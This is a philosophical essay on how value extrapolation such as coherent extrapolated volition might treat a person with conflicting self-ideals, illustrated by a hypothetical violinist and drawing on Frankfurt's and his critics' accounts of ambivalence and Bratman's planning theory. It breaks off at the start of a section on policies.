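# When one person's ideals of who to become conflict: ambivalence and the extrapolation of individual values

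## What value extrapolation is, and the person who wants to be two people

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want under better conditions, for instance if they knew more, had longer to think, or were closer to the person they wish to be. The person imagined under those conditions is the *idealised self*, and that self's wishes are the person's *extrapolated volition*. The idea matters in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people really want them to, because requests are a poor guide to what people want. People ask for things in haste, in a bad mood or because of a factual mistake. A friend can question such a request, but a very powerful machine that simply carried it out might do irreversible damage.

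The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that such a machine should start by acting on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions share. He did not offer the essay as a finished theory, and noted before publishing it that it was already out of date.

An obvious worry about CEV is that people disagree with one another. Another arises earlier, because a single person's ideals can conflict. CEV starts by extrapolating from individual minds and appeals to the person each of us wishes to be, but some people wish to be two different people and cannot be both.

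### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky introduces volition with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. You know that it is in B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for that sense. He argues that giving Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed to find it empty and would wish he had chosen B, whereas he would have been content with B. He chose A only because he wanted the diamond and guessed it was there, and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

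The case is so easy because these considerations all agree. In particular, Fred can regret A but has no reason to regret B.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on the online reference site Arbital, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you imagine what your friend would ask for if they could see the shelf.

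Extrapolation gets harder as the question gets bigger. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know how he would want a well-meaning AI to be written. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself. Even so, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. Although he does not know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them.

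Yudkowsky calls the procedure for extrapolating a person's volition the *dynamic*. It takes in knowledge about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and outputs a reading of his volition. It approximates fairly concrete changes to one person, such as giving them new knowledge, having them sit and think for a year, or letting them grow up for fifty more years and seeing what they come to believe. Yudkowsky points out that the label guarantees nothing, since a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves could also be called a dynamic. The reading therefore depends heavily on which changes the dynamic makes to the person, and most of the formula for CEV is a list of those changes.

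### The clauses of CEV

The formula defines our coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It counts only where the extrapolation converges and our wishes cohere rather than interfere with one another. Our wishes must also be extrapolated and interpreted as we would want them to be.

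The diamond example illustrates *knew more*. To illustrate *thought faster*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends the phrase to include thinking better. He includes *had grown up farther together* because people form their views in company, and he does not want the dynamic to work out who you would become alone in a padded cell. Convergence and coherence mostly concern humanity as a whole. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of people might outweigh a minor, muddled one in 60 per cent.

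The phrase *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* applies to each person separately. Before determining what Fred's volition favours, the dynamic checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards it. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* refers to the dynamic's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

The important clause for a divided person is *were more the people we wished we were*. Yudkowsky says that everyone has parts they would change if they could. His example is again Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, and that the rest is rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When the AI extrapolates Fred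 some years ahead, he stops believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. When it reduces the hatred in its extrapolation, he recoils from the killing. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

Fred is a good example, and a convenient one, because he has one ideal and the only thing opposing it is a hatred he would disown. There is therefore little doubt about which side of him the dynamic should strengthen. The phrase "the people we wished we were" is plural because there are many of us, and it leaves open how many people each of us wishes to be.

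Arbital's version comes closer to the difficulty. It divides the extrapolation of an individual into more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. Arbital adds in parentheses that self-control raises further questions about which parts of the self ought to control which others. Fred's case doesn't require answering those questions.

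### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how uncertain, confused or remote an extrapolation is. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated volition is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes. If you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, there is no spread. There is spread if the most anyone can predict is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one, because the outcome depends on quantum randomness, on facts nobody knows or on computations too large to carry out.

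*Muddle* is the degree to which a volition contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to you as you are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the volition became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, you would find it blankly incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous. Fred's diamond is a short-distance case, and his change of heart about Steve is a medium-distance one. Yudkowsky thinks friends should keep to short distances, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

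Taking account of someone's wish to be a better person can increase or reduce the spread. A person who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia, which removes an uncertainty. But Yudkowsky also remarks that doubt about what kind of person to be "may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions". He says little more about it. A person's idea of who to become affects where they live, which friendships they keep up, how they spend a free evening and what they feel ashamed of, so having two such ideas creates doubt about all of these at once. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to hold back instead of guessing where spread and muddle are high, but that does not help here, because they may be high across most of the person's life.

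### Mira

A *self-ideal* is a conception of the kind of person one sincerely wants to become. It is broader than a goal such as winning a competition, which one could achieve by luck or by cheating. The ideal of being a serious musician, for example, includes what one notices, what one finds tempting and what one would be ashamed of. "Sincerely" rules out ideals that a person professes for show or under pressure. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described something similar in *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961): "Men make for themselves pictures of ideal forms of life." He added that sharply conflicting pictures may captivate the same individual at different times.

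Suppose a violinist named Mira has three lives open to her. She can perform abroad (P), return to live with her family and care for them (F), or teach music near home (T). She sincerely wants to become a great artist and, just as sincerely, a devoted daughter and neighbour.

Harry Frankfurt, whose work is the starting point for most writing on ambivalence, required that the two sides be inherently opposed, not just in conflict because of circumstances. *The Benefits of Ambivalence and the Context of Suicide Intervention*, by Ventham and Coninx, illustrates what this excludes with someone who wants both pistachio ice cream and lemon sorbet but can't have both, only because the cone is too small or they don't have enough money. The paper's example of real ambivalence is Aoife, an academic who must move to Italy to advance in her field but wants just as deeply to stay near her family, friends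 and partner. It calls her two desires unavoidably exclusive. I doubt they are. If the institute opened a branch in her home town, she could have the career and stay near her partner, though she might miss the adventure, so her conflict looks rather like the one over ice cream.

Mira's conflict extends to her motives. The artist she hopes to become needs a hunger to excel and a readiness to leave the phone unanswered in the week before a concert. The daughter she hopes to become would see both as cold. That daughter needs to be content with being useful, and glad to put down the violin when somebody calls from the next room, but the artist would see such contentment as a way of hiding from the work. Cheap flights or a concert hall at the end of her parents' street would not help, because Mira would still have to cultivate one set of motives or the other, and each is a fault by the other ideal's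 standards. T would give her some music and some family, but it would not settle which motives to cultivate.

People are often tempted to redescribe such conflicts so that they disappear. Feldman and Hazlett notice this temptation in *In Defense of Ambivalence* when they discuss John, who grew up in an Inuit community whose annual whale hunt he loves, and who at college came to care as deeply about animals. In their telling, neither a quota on the hunt nor a robot whale would satisfy him. They also warn against requiring too strictly that the two desires be inherently opposed. Even a smoker who endorses both her wish to smoke and her wish not to could say that she ultimately wants only pleasure and health, and that tobacco only happens to damage health. On a strict reading, then, hardly anyone would be ambivalent. Ambivalence seems better treated as a matter of degree, and Mira is highly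 ambivalent.

Making Mira more the person she wishes she were means strengthening both the artist and the daughter in her, and these instructions conflict. Strengthening the artist may lead her to think of the pull of home as sentimentality, while strengthening the daughter may weaken her ambition until she wonders what it was for. Asking her beforehand which desires should count doesn't help much, because as an artist she would leave out the guilt and as a daughter she would leave out the ambition. Unlike Fred, she could regret either outcome.

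In Yudkowsky's terms, Mira's case involves spread if small accidents would decide which of the two people she becomes, and muddle if she would long for home when abroad and for the stage when at home. Neither term quite describes her conflict. Spread concerns prediction, and a good enough model might show that she would take P every time. There would then be no spread, but she could still be at odds with herself as she boarded the plane. Muddle is closer, but people can also be muddled about trivial choices. Arbital's example of incoherent preference is a person who would pick onions over pineapple on a pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. Those preferences are incoherent, but they don't involve anyone's idea of who to become.

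### Ambivalence and the conditions that resemble it

Mira's condition is called *ambivalence*, a conflict between attitudes in which the person identifies with both sides. The vocabulary comes from Frankfurt. A desire for a cigarette or a concert is a first-order desire, and a desire about which desires to have or act on is a *higher-order desire*. To *identify* with a desire is to endorse it as one's own rather than resist it as foreign. Frankfurt called the absence of ambivalence *wholeheartedness* and thought it the healthy state of the will, though Feldman and Hazlett, among others, disagree. The definition of ambivalence is less disputed. Feldman and Hazlett say that an ambivalent person identifies with an inconsistent set of desires. Justin Coates, as reported by Ventham and Coninx, adds that the desires must be integral to the person's practical identity, so the person gives up something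 that means a great deal to them however the conflict ends.

Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, describes two forms of the difficulty. Some people cannot decide whether to accept a desire as their own. Others accept two desires but cannot rank them, like a man who wants both to raise children well and to devote himself intensely to his career. Mira accepts both of her desires, though on a bad day in the practice room she may wonder whether the ambition is her own or her teacher's. Swindell treats ambivalence as a structure of the will that typically, but not always, makes a person feel torn.

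One disagreement about how to define ambivalence does affect Mira. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, count a person as ambivalent only while she wants a thing, wants its opposite, and judges neither to be better. On their account, Mira stops being ambivalent once she concludes that P is better, even if she still firmly stands behind F. Swindell recognises both "paralysing" ambivalence, in which a person cannot make up her mind, and "residual" ambivalence, in which she has made up her mind but still feels the pull of the other desire. Swindell's broader definition suits the question of extrapolation better, because an AI that modelled Mira after she reached her conclusion would still find both ideals.

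Several other conditions look much like ambivalence from the outside. Most conflicts of desire are only between first-order desires. Mira, for example, wants to rehearse tonight and also wants to go to a friend's dinner. She doesn't object to having either desire, but she can't do both. Swindell gives the example of choosing between steak and a vegetarian meal, which becomes ambivalence only if the diner is also conflicted about whether pleasure or health should motivate her.

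A weak-willed person has taken a side and acts against it. A reluctant smoker craves the cigarette but is wholly against smoking. If Mira had settled on P, regarded her homesickness as a mere failing, and caught the train home anyway, she would be weak-willed, not ambivalent. Swindell admits that the boundary blurs when the person also stands behind the tempting desire. For example, a man decides to marry his fiancée, with whom he has a young daughter, rather than become a priest, but he still feels drawn to the priesthood whenever he drives past a church. He is both ambivalent and tempted, and if he ran off to be ordained, he would be weak-willed as well.

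That man has decided, so his trouble cannot be indecision. Feldman and Hazlett give the example of an éclair that you want because it is delicious and do not want because it is unhealthy. You can flip a coin, eat it, and be just as ambivalent afterwards. Indecision also occurs without ambivalence. For example, Mira might dither for a week between two flats in the same street.

Indifference is nearly the reverse of ambivalence, although in everyday English "I'm ambivalent" often means "I don't mind". An indifferent person has too little desire on either side, rather than plenty on both. Swindell's example of indifference is Meursault, the narrator of Camus's *The Stranger*, who neither endorses nor rejects his desire for Marie.

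Fred's problem was factual uncertainty, the kind of problem that extrapolation handles best. Mira may not know whether she plays well enough for a career abroad, or how much care her parents will need, and finding out could well decide what she does. If she learned that no orchestra would hire her, P would no longer be possible. But she might still want to be that artist, and still think less of herself for being content without that career.

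Changing one's mind is harder to distinguish from ambivalence. Strawson's individual may hold one picture of the good life in the morning and an incompatible one by the evening. If Mira cares only for the stage on Monday and thinks on Tuesday that the stage was vanity, she has a single ideal at any given moment. But Feldman and Hazlett allow that ambivalence can take the form of swinging between moments of relative single-mindedness, so a record of her moods would not show whether she is ambivalent or has changed her mind. One would also have to ask whether she still grants on Monday that home has a claim on her.

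The questions below are rough tests. A "yes" suggests the condition on the left. Mira is ambivalent, so she answers "no" to all of them.

| Condition | Test question |
|---|---|
| Conflict of first-order desires | Would the conflict vanish if circumstances let her do both? |
| Weakness of will | Has she taken one side, and does she disown the desire that moves her? |
| Indecision | Would simply making a choice end the conflict? |
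| Indifference | Could she lose either life without minding? |
| Factual uncertainty | Would learning the relevant facts end the conflict? |
| Change of mind over time | When one ideal has hold of her, does the other lose all claim on her? |

An extrapolation of Mira's wishes could treat her conflict in three ways. It could *settle* the conflict by identifying one ideal, or one ranking of P, F and T, as what she would want on reflection. It could *preserve* the conflict by treating both ideals as hers, so that anyone acting on her behalf has to leave room for both. Or it could treat the answer as *indeterminate*, meaning that there is no fact, even an undiscovered one, about which ideal should prevail.

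## Frankfurt's requirement of wholeheartedness and its critics

If there is something wrong with Mira simply because she is divided, an AI that settled her conflict would do her some good whichever ideal it favoured. Harry Frankfurt thought such division was a fault in a person's will. His argument rests on an account of what makes a desire someone's own, which he revised twice in response to criticism.

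### The hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have higher-order desires. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) gives the example of Sharon, who enjoys smoking marijuana but wishes she didn't want to, because she believes she would be a better mother if she stopped. Her wish is a second-order desire because it is about her desire to smoke.

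Some second-order desires are about which desire should move you to act. Frankfurt called these *second-order volitions*. Mira may be glad that she enjoys applause, but not want applause to be what gets her onto the stage. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is what makes someone a person, and he called a creature without them a *wanton*. A wanton can be clever and can work out how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

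To show what identifying with a desire adds, Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes a father who adores his son but suddenly finds in himself a desire to kill him. Firing a pistol would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt thinks the father has no reason at all to fire, because he doesn't identify with the desire. Some philosophers would say that he has at least a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh, a view Frankfurt finds preposterous. On Frankfurt's view, a desire by itself gives a person only the problem of deciding whether to accept it or disown it. If he accepts it, he gives it some place among his priorities, however low. If he disowns it, he gives it no place, and it becomes what Frankfurt calls an outlaw.

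Frankfurt counts even weary resignation as acceptance. It also doesn't matter how the person came to have the desire. If Mira took her ambition from her teacher, she can still make it hers by accepting it.

### The regress, and two ways of stopping it

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson identified the weak point in Frankfurt's account. If a first-order desire is mine because I have a second-order desire in its favour, what makes the second-order desire mine? A third-order desire would raise the same question, and so on. The problem is most pressing for someone like Mira, whose second-order desires conflict. Frankfurt had said a person could end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Watson replied that this was arbitrary, because it amounted to refusing to answer further questions.

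In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his idea of decisive commitment had been obscure, and he defended it with an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose you add up a column of figures and then check the total. You could keep checking for ever, but once your results agree and you have no reason to expect a different one, continuing is pointless and stopping isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a person who endorses one of her desires can stop asking whether she endorses that endorsement, and so on, when she finds no conflict or doubt among her endorsements. By deciding at that point, she makes the desire fully her own.

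The analogy answers Watson's objection only when the sums agree, and Mira's don't. She gets one total as an artist and another as a daughter. If she stopped there and chose one, she would be doing just what Watson complained about.

Frankfurt himself was not content with the answer, and in *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is *satisfied* with having it. Satisfaction, in the definition that Peeters quotes, is a state of the whole psychic system that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Defining satisfaction as an absence is clever because it adds no further attitude of approval that the person would have to approve of in turn. Sharon, fully recovered from an addiction to marijuana, would be satisfied with her rejection of it if she had no inclination to reconsider.

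Satisfaction in this sense needn't be pleasant. Frankfurt compares it to Spinoza's *acquiescentia in se ipso*, which he takes literally as acquiescing to being the person one is, perhaps without enthusiasm.

Peeters objects that this fits poorly with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active, since merely lacking an inclination to change isn't something anyone does. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a reappraisal of Frankfurt's approach, replies that critics often overlook his aim of helping us think about how people avoid being passive in what they care about. Michael Bratman borrowed the idea for his account of self-governing policies.

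### Wholehearted people can still have conflicting desires

Wholeheartedness doesn't require that a person's desires all agree. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on a recent achievement but notices that he also has a spiteful wish to injure him. The man sides with the compliment and disowns the spite, though he may still feel it as strongly as before. Peeters explains that the conflict, which had been over which of two desires the man wanted to act on, is now between him and one of his desires.

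Feldman and Hazlett use the reluctant smoker to point out that a wholehearted person may have neither peace of mind nor self-control. If Mira became wholehearted about performing abroad, she might still cry after phone calls home, but she would no longer treat the tears as a sign of something she really wanted.

How much she would have to give up depends on which passages of Frankfurt one reads. Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, takes him to mean that the reasons for the rejected side must stop counting at all. Swindell finds that Frankfurt wavers over whether ambivalence is a failure to accept a desire or a failure to rank desires already accepted. Swindell's example of a failure to rank is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or lose his men. He knows that he stands behind both his love for her and his concern for them.

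If wholeheartedness requires only putting one's desires in order, Frankfurt's requirement is much milder. Mira could rank music above family, keep both, and count as wholehearted. His remark that an accepted desire may have a very low place among one's priorities is compatible with this. But a ranking would only partly help Mira, because her two ideals call for opposed motives as well as different uses of her time. If she puts music first, she knows not to pick up the phone in the week before a concert, but she still doesn't know whether to be ashamed of not answering.

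### The argument against ambivalence

Frankfurt's case against ambivalence is spread over several books and essays, from which Feldman and Hazlett collect the main passages. It can be set out like this:

1. There is no univocal fact about what an ambivalent person wants.
2. Whatever she does, she defeats part of her own will.
3. A will divided in this way is therefore unhealthy.
4. Nobody wants ambivalence for its own sake.
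5. So people should be wholehearted where they can.

Frankfurt called ambivalence "a disease of the will". But he also wrote that in some circumstances it is only reasonable to feel drawn in several directions, and he regards uncertainty and ambivalence, except in extreme forms, as too common to count as pathological. They come with the human ability to step back and look at oneself, which also lets people reason about what to do and care about anything. The fairest reading is that ambivalence is always bad in some way, but that people sometimes have to live with it.

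### Premise 1: no univocal fact about what she wants

Frankfurt wrote that ambivalence is "an enemy of truth". He meant that there is no truth for ambivalent people to tell about what they prefer, not that they lie about themselves. They don't prefer either alternative, and they don't like the two equally.

Feldman and Hazlett accept the indeterminacy and ask why it should be bad. They imagine Eddie, who is losing his hair. At first he is definitely not bald, later he definitely is, and in between there is no fact about whether he is bald. His life doesn't get worse when he enters the middle period or better when he leaves it. Being truthful means telling the truths there are, and doesn't require anyone to create more of them.

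Frankfurt has a good reply to this. Eddie can ignore his hair, but nobody can work out how to live without drawing on what they care about. Frankfurt argues that nothing is important in itself, and that things are important to a person only because of what she actually cares about. She therefore has to know what she cares about before she can ask what she *should* care about. He adds in a footnote that his account could easily include what people *would* care about if they were properly acquainted with it, which is close to value extrapolation. So any gap in the facts about what Mira cares about is a gap in what both she and an extrapolator have to work with.

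But the gap may be smaller than premise 1 suggests. Gunnarsson considers the view that people make themselves who they are by embracing some of their desires and not others. On the version he attributes to Frankfurt, an ambivalent person hasn't finished doing this, so it is not yet settled who she is. Gunnarsson finds that too demanding, because someone who has embraced two opposed ways of life has already distinguished them from the things she merely happens to want, and she can clearly describe herself as committed to both.

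This seems right about Mira. It is a fact that she wants to be both a great artist and a devoted daughter, and an AI that reported only one of these would misreport her. There may be no fact about which comes first. Premise 1 is true if "what she wants" means a ranking, and false if it means the things she stands behind.

### Premise 2: whatever she does defeats part of her will

Frankfurt compares ambivalence to contradicting oneself. Someone who both accepts and denies a judgement is bound to be wrong, and someone who is both for and against a course of action is bound to act against herself.

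Feldman and Hazlett question how much this comparison shows. If you want both a chicken sandwich and a cheeseburger but can afford only one, one of your desires will go unsatisfied, yet you aren't irrational for having both. They also think Frankfurt picks the wrong kind of contradiction. Sergio, an example they discuss at length, has one desire to date a man and another not to date him, rather than a single absurd desire to both date and not date him. That is more like holding two beliefs that can't both be true, which some epistemologists think can be rational. The standard example is an author who believes every statement in her book but, being modest, also believes that at least one of them is false.

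The cheeseburger case isn't really a counterexample to Frankfurt's view, because someone who wants the sandwich has nothing against the cheeseburger. The modest author is a better one. She has good grounds for each of her beliefs and would lose something by giving up any of them, and Mira could say much the same about her two loves.

Frankfurt also made the more practical claim that conflict within the will "precludes behavioral effectiveness". This is too strong, because John, who loves both his community's whale hunt and the whales, can go through the reasons on each side and decide whether to join the hunt. Feldman and Hazlett concede that his action won't express a coherent will and that he will in this respect act like a wanton. But they concede too much, because John cares a great deal, in both directions, about which desire he acts on, and a wanton doesn't care.

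Gunnarsson gives the most sustained reply to premise 2. His example comes from the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value his life and friendships there. Gunnarsson goes beyond the film by supposing that Brasco genuinely wants to live both as an agent and as a criminal. Taking everything into account, Brasco can't conclude that either life is better, or that they are equally good. The conflict is inherent, because in one life he promotes values that he works against in the other. Gunnarsson describes five ways Brasco might react.

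| Reaction | What Brasco does | Is he wholehearted afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Chooses one life and no longer gives any weight to what drew him to the other | Yes |
| Transformation | Finds a third life that combines some of what he liked in each, such as exciting work mostly on the side of the law | Yes |
| Residual ambivalence | Chooses one life or a compromise, but feels the loss of what it leaves out | No |
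| Division | Lives both lives separately and stops asking which is better | Yes, in each life separately |
| Radical ambivalence | Lives both lives separately and keeps asking which is better, without finding an answer | No |

Frankfurt often seems to recommend rejection. The philosopher Carol Rovane defends division, which she thinks can be rational because each life is coherent on its own terms. Gunnarsson himself defends radical ambivalence. He imagines Brasco as a policeman in Berlin on weekdays and a criminal in New York at weekends. If Brasco sees a crime while on duty, he makes the arrest with his full attention and goes back to his deliberations afterwards. As long as he doesn't work for the gang he is trying to destroy, his actions in one city won't undo his actions in the other.

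Frankfurt had said that ambivalence involves a kind of self-betrayal. Gunnarsson argues, against him, that only radical ambivalence lets Brasco be true to himself. Rejecting one life or accepting a compromise would require Brasco to cut away part of who he currently is, and division would require him to give up the question, which is also part of who he is.

Much here depends on the word "currently". Gunnarsson isn't discussing a person who simply stops being ambivalent, and he says that being true to oneself doesn't justify every sacrifice and that he hasn't judged whether Brasco's life is rational or moral. Dividing that life between two cities doesn't fully answer Frankfurt, because it keeps Brasco's actions from interfering with each other, but every weekend he still works against something he stands for. Gunnarsson does show that a person can oppose himself in this way and still act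 decisively and know who he is.

Mira would find radical ambivalence harder than Brasco does, even with cheap flights, because she would have to alternate between characters, whereas he alternates between jobs. When she came home, she would still have the hunger to excel that she had built up on tour.

Gunnarsson reads most defenders of ambivalence as defending only the residual kind. He includes Patricia Marino, who argued in 2011 that holding values that can't be realised together need not be irrational or self-undermining. On this view, Mira could take the job abroad, act on that decision competently, and still value what she is missing at home. Part of her will would be defeated, as Frankfurt says, but that doesn't settle whether her will is unhealthy.

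### Premise 3: a divided will is unhealthy

Feldman and Hazlett interpret "unhealthy" in terms of well-being. They take Frankfurt to be recommending wholeheartedness as the more reliable way to live well. Refuting that recommendation would take a recognisable pattern of cases in which ambivalence is better, not just a few odd exceptions, in the way that Britain's practice of driving on the left refutes the advice that keeping to the right is always safer.

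They look for the pattern in romance. Sergio has been seeing David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, and like the same silly 1980s television programmes. But David is bored by books and ideas, and groans when Sergio analyses the sexual politics of *Magnum, P.I.* Sergio wonders whether his attraction is shallow and whether he is being a snob. Part of him wants to keep seeing David and part wants to leave.

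Feldman and Hazlett describe several ways in which Sergio might be worse off if he were wholehearted:

- He might leave David and be miserably lonely.
- He might commit himself to a serious relationship when he is happier with a casual one.
- He might love David blindly, and so miss faults that it would be safer to notice.
- He might take one side and then live with feelings on the other side that he regards as alien and can't get rid of.

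These cases don't all have the same force. If Sergio is lonely after leaving David, being alone is what hurts him, and loving somebody else wholeheartedly would presumably suit him better than staying ambivalent about David. Feldman and Hazlett answer that the question is what *would* happen to Sergio, as he is, if he became wholehearted, not what could happen if he were luckier. That is fair, but it makes ambivalence only the least bad option. The case of blind love is stronger. David is both good company and incurious, so Sergio's mixed feelings are an accurate response to him.

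Justin Coates goes further and argues that wholeheartedness can itself be a defect in a will. One of his examples is very close to Mira's. An agent torn between realising herself and meeting her obligations to her family has to decide, but if she properly appreciates the reasons for the option she gives up, she has reason to stay ambivalent afterwards. Similarly, Coates thinks Agamemnon is so terrible because he comes to endorse his daughter's death wholeheartedly. But Coates doesn't defend every kind of ambivalence. He thinks a man who has ended an affair and returned to his partner has good reason to try to get rid of his lingering feelings.

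Frankfurt could reply that Coates assumes what he needs to prove. If things matter to a person only through what she cares about, then Mira's reasons to look after her parents depend on her caring about home, and they would stop being reasons for her if she stopped caring. But she does care about home, and Frankfurt says that caring about something means wanting to go on wanting it, and feeling it as a lapse if the desire fades. On his own account, then, she would regard the cure as a loss and try to resist it for as long as she cared about what she was losing.

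David Velleman objects that Frankfurt's remedy for ambivalence may itself be an illness. His example is Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. In Freud's explanation, as Peeters recounts it, the man became ill because he acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred, not because he had both feelings. As a result, the two feelings survived unmixed and kept pulling him violently in opposite directions. Velleman concludes that the Rat Man was suffering from something very like Frankfurt's remedy, because he had tried to separate himself from one of his own emotions.

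Frankfurt answered in 2002 that repressing a desire means hiding it from oneself, whereas disowning a desire doesn't require hiding it and may even rule that out. The man with the spiteful wish, for example, is fully aware of his spite. Frankfurt could also have appealed to his definition of satisfaction, which covers the whole psychic system. Under that definition, a man tormented by repressed hatred of his father can't be satisfied, however sincerely he says that he loves him.

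These are good answers, but Frankfurt did not keep wholeheartedness and repression apart in his own writing. In his 2004 lectures, he described how people push away unacceptable desires by a sort of psychic immune response, which can start without their awareness and which sets up "barriers of repression and inhibition". Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends wholeheartedness against criticism like Velleman's by arguing that the best version of it is in Frankfurt's earlier work. Even he agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about the role of repression.

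One case history, read through Freud's theory, is weak evidence that disowning a desire generally makes people ill. But it does show how hard it can be to tell wholeheartedness from repression. An extrapolation of Mira's wishes might end with a calm woman in Vienna who never thinks of home. She may have considered her old ideal and given it up, or she may have repressed it. She might give the same report in either case, so an AI would have to examine how she became calm.

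### Premise 4: nobody wants ambivalence for its own sake

Frankfurt wrote that ambivalence is "never desirable as such or for its own sake", and held that nobody can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent.

Feldman and Hazlett answer with the example of John, who cares about both whales and his community's hunting tradition. He thinks the hunters are missing something about whales and his fellow activists are missing something about tradition, so he would betray one of his values by joining either group wholeheartedly. He wouldn't even wish that he had never come to care about whales or about the tradition, because a person who wished that would already have taken sides. In a sense, a wholehearted John would also no longer be John, because caring about both is distinctive of him.

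To address whether John wants his ambivalence for its own sake, Feldman and Hazlett compare it to hard exercise. Nobody enjoys a long run for being painful and exhausting, but a runner can't have the enjoyment without the effort. Similarly, John can't be loyal to both goods without being ambivalent, so in valuing his double loyalty he values his ambivalence too.

Frankfurt could insist that John values the two loyalties and merely puts up with the division between them. Strictly speaking, that seems correct, so premise 4 stands. But the premise supports the conclusion less than it appears to, because people may want to keep a state they don't value for its own sake. Hardly anyone wants grief for its own sake, for example, but most people would refuse a pill that removed it the day after a loved one's funeral.

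### Agency, well-being and rival ideals

A person can be an agent without being wholehearted about everything they care about. John and Sergio still make decisions, and the imagined Brasco makes them very briskly. It is more plausible that an agent needs some settled commitments, since a person with none would have nothing to deliberate from. Feldman and Hazlett allow that some wholeheartedness may be necessary for a meaningful life, or even for being a person. But they point out that having some mass is necessary too, and nobody concludes that more mass is better. Mira easily meets this weaker requirement. She has no doubt that music matters or that she loves her parents, and this is why she is in difficulty. Feldman and Hazlett notice the same thing about people who are wholehearted about both their work and their activism. The more such commitments a person has, the more likely it is that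 some of them will conflict.

Wholeheartedness plausibly aids well-being. Being torn is often painful, and an ambivalent person can be hard on others, as David's case may show. But Frankfurt, in discussing Spinoza, says that contentment with oneself may come with terrible suffering, disappointment and failure, and that it isn't enough to make a life good. The critics' examples are mostly invented. They make it credible that ambivalence can be better for some people in quite ordinary circumstances, but they can't establish how often it is.

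The arguments seem to leave wholeheartedness as one ideal among others. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* describes a rival model of integrity, an ideal of humility on which the self is multiple and precarious and inner conflict is not a defect of character. Some people are drawn to that ideal and others find it exhausting. Mira might be so tired of being torn that she sincerely wishes to become someone who could choose one life and let go of the other. If so, that wish belongs in any extrapolation of what she wants, along with her ideals of the artist and the daughter. John has no such wish, so an AI that made him wholehearted for his own good would be acting on Frankfurt's ideal instead of his.

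## Bratman's self-governing policies

Mira has to live somewhere next year, even if she never becomes wholehearted. Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how she could commit to a place without concluding that one of her ideals is better.

### Plans and their norms

Bratman treats an intention as a commitment, which differs from even a very strong desire in how it affects later thinking. If Mira intends to audition in Vienna in March, she stops asking whether to audition, starts asking how to get there, and turns down a job that would keep her at home that week. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman says that plans settle practical questions, pose new ones about means, and filter the possible answers.

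People need plans partly because they can't reconsider everything all the time. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to spend two hours studying for an exam. Until the two hours are up, she needn't think about films, the gym or an extra shift at the restaurant.

Bratman thinks rational planners follow certain norms. *Consistency* forbids intending two things you believe you can't both do. *Means-end coherence* forbids intending an end without intending the means you believe you must now intend in order to achieve it. *Stability* forbids dropping a plan without a good enough reason.

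Ends don't have to be consistent the way intentions do. Bratman remarks that people often have ends they know they can't all achieve. So Mira can want to be both a great artist and a devoted daughter without violating any norm of planning. She would violate one if she planned to spend the same year both on tour and at her parents' bedside.

### Policies about what counts as a reason

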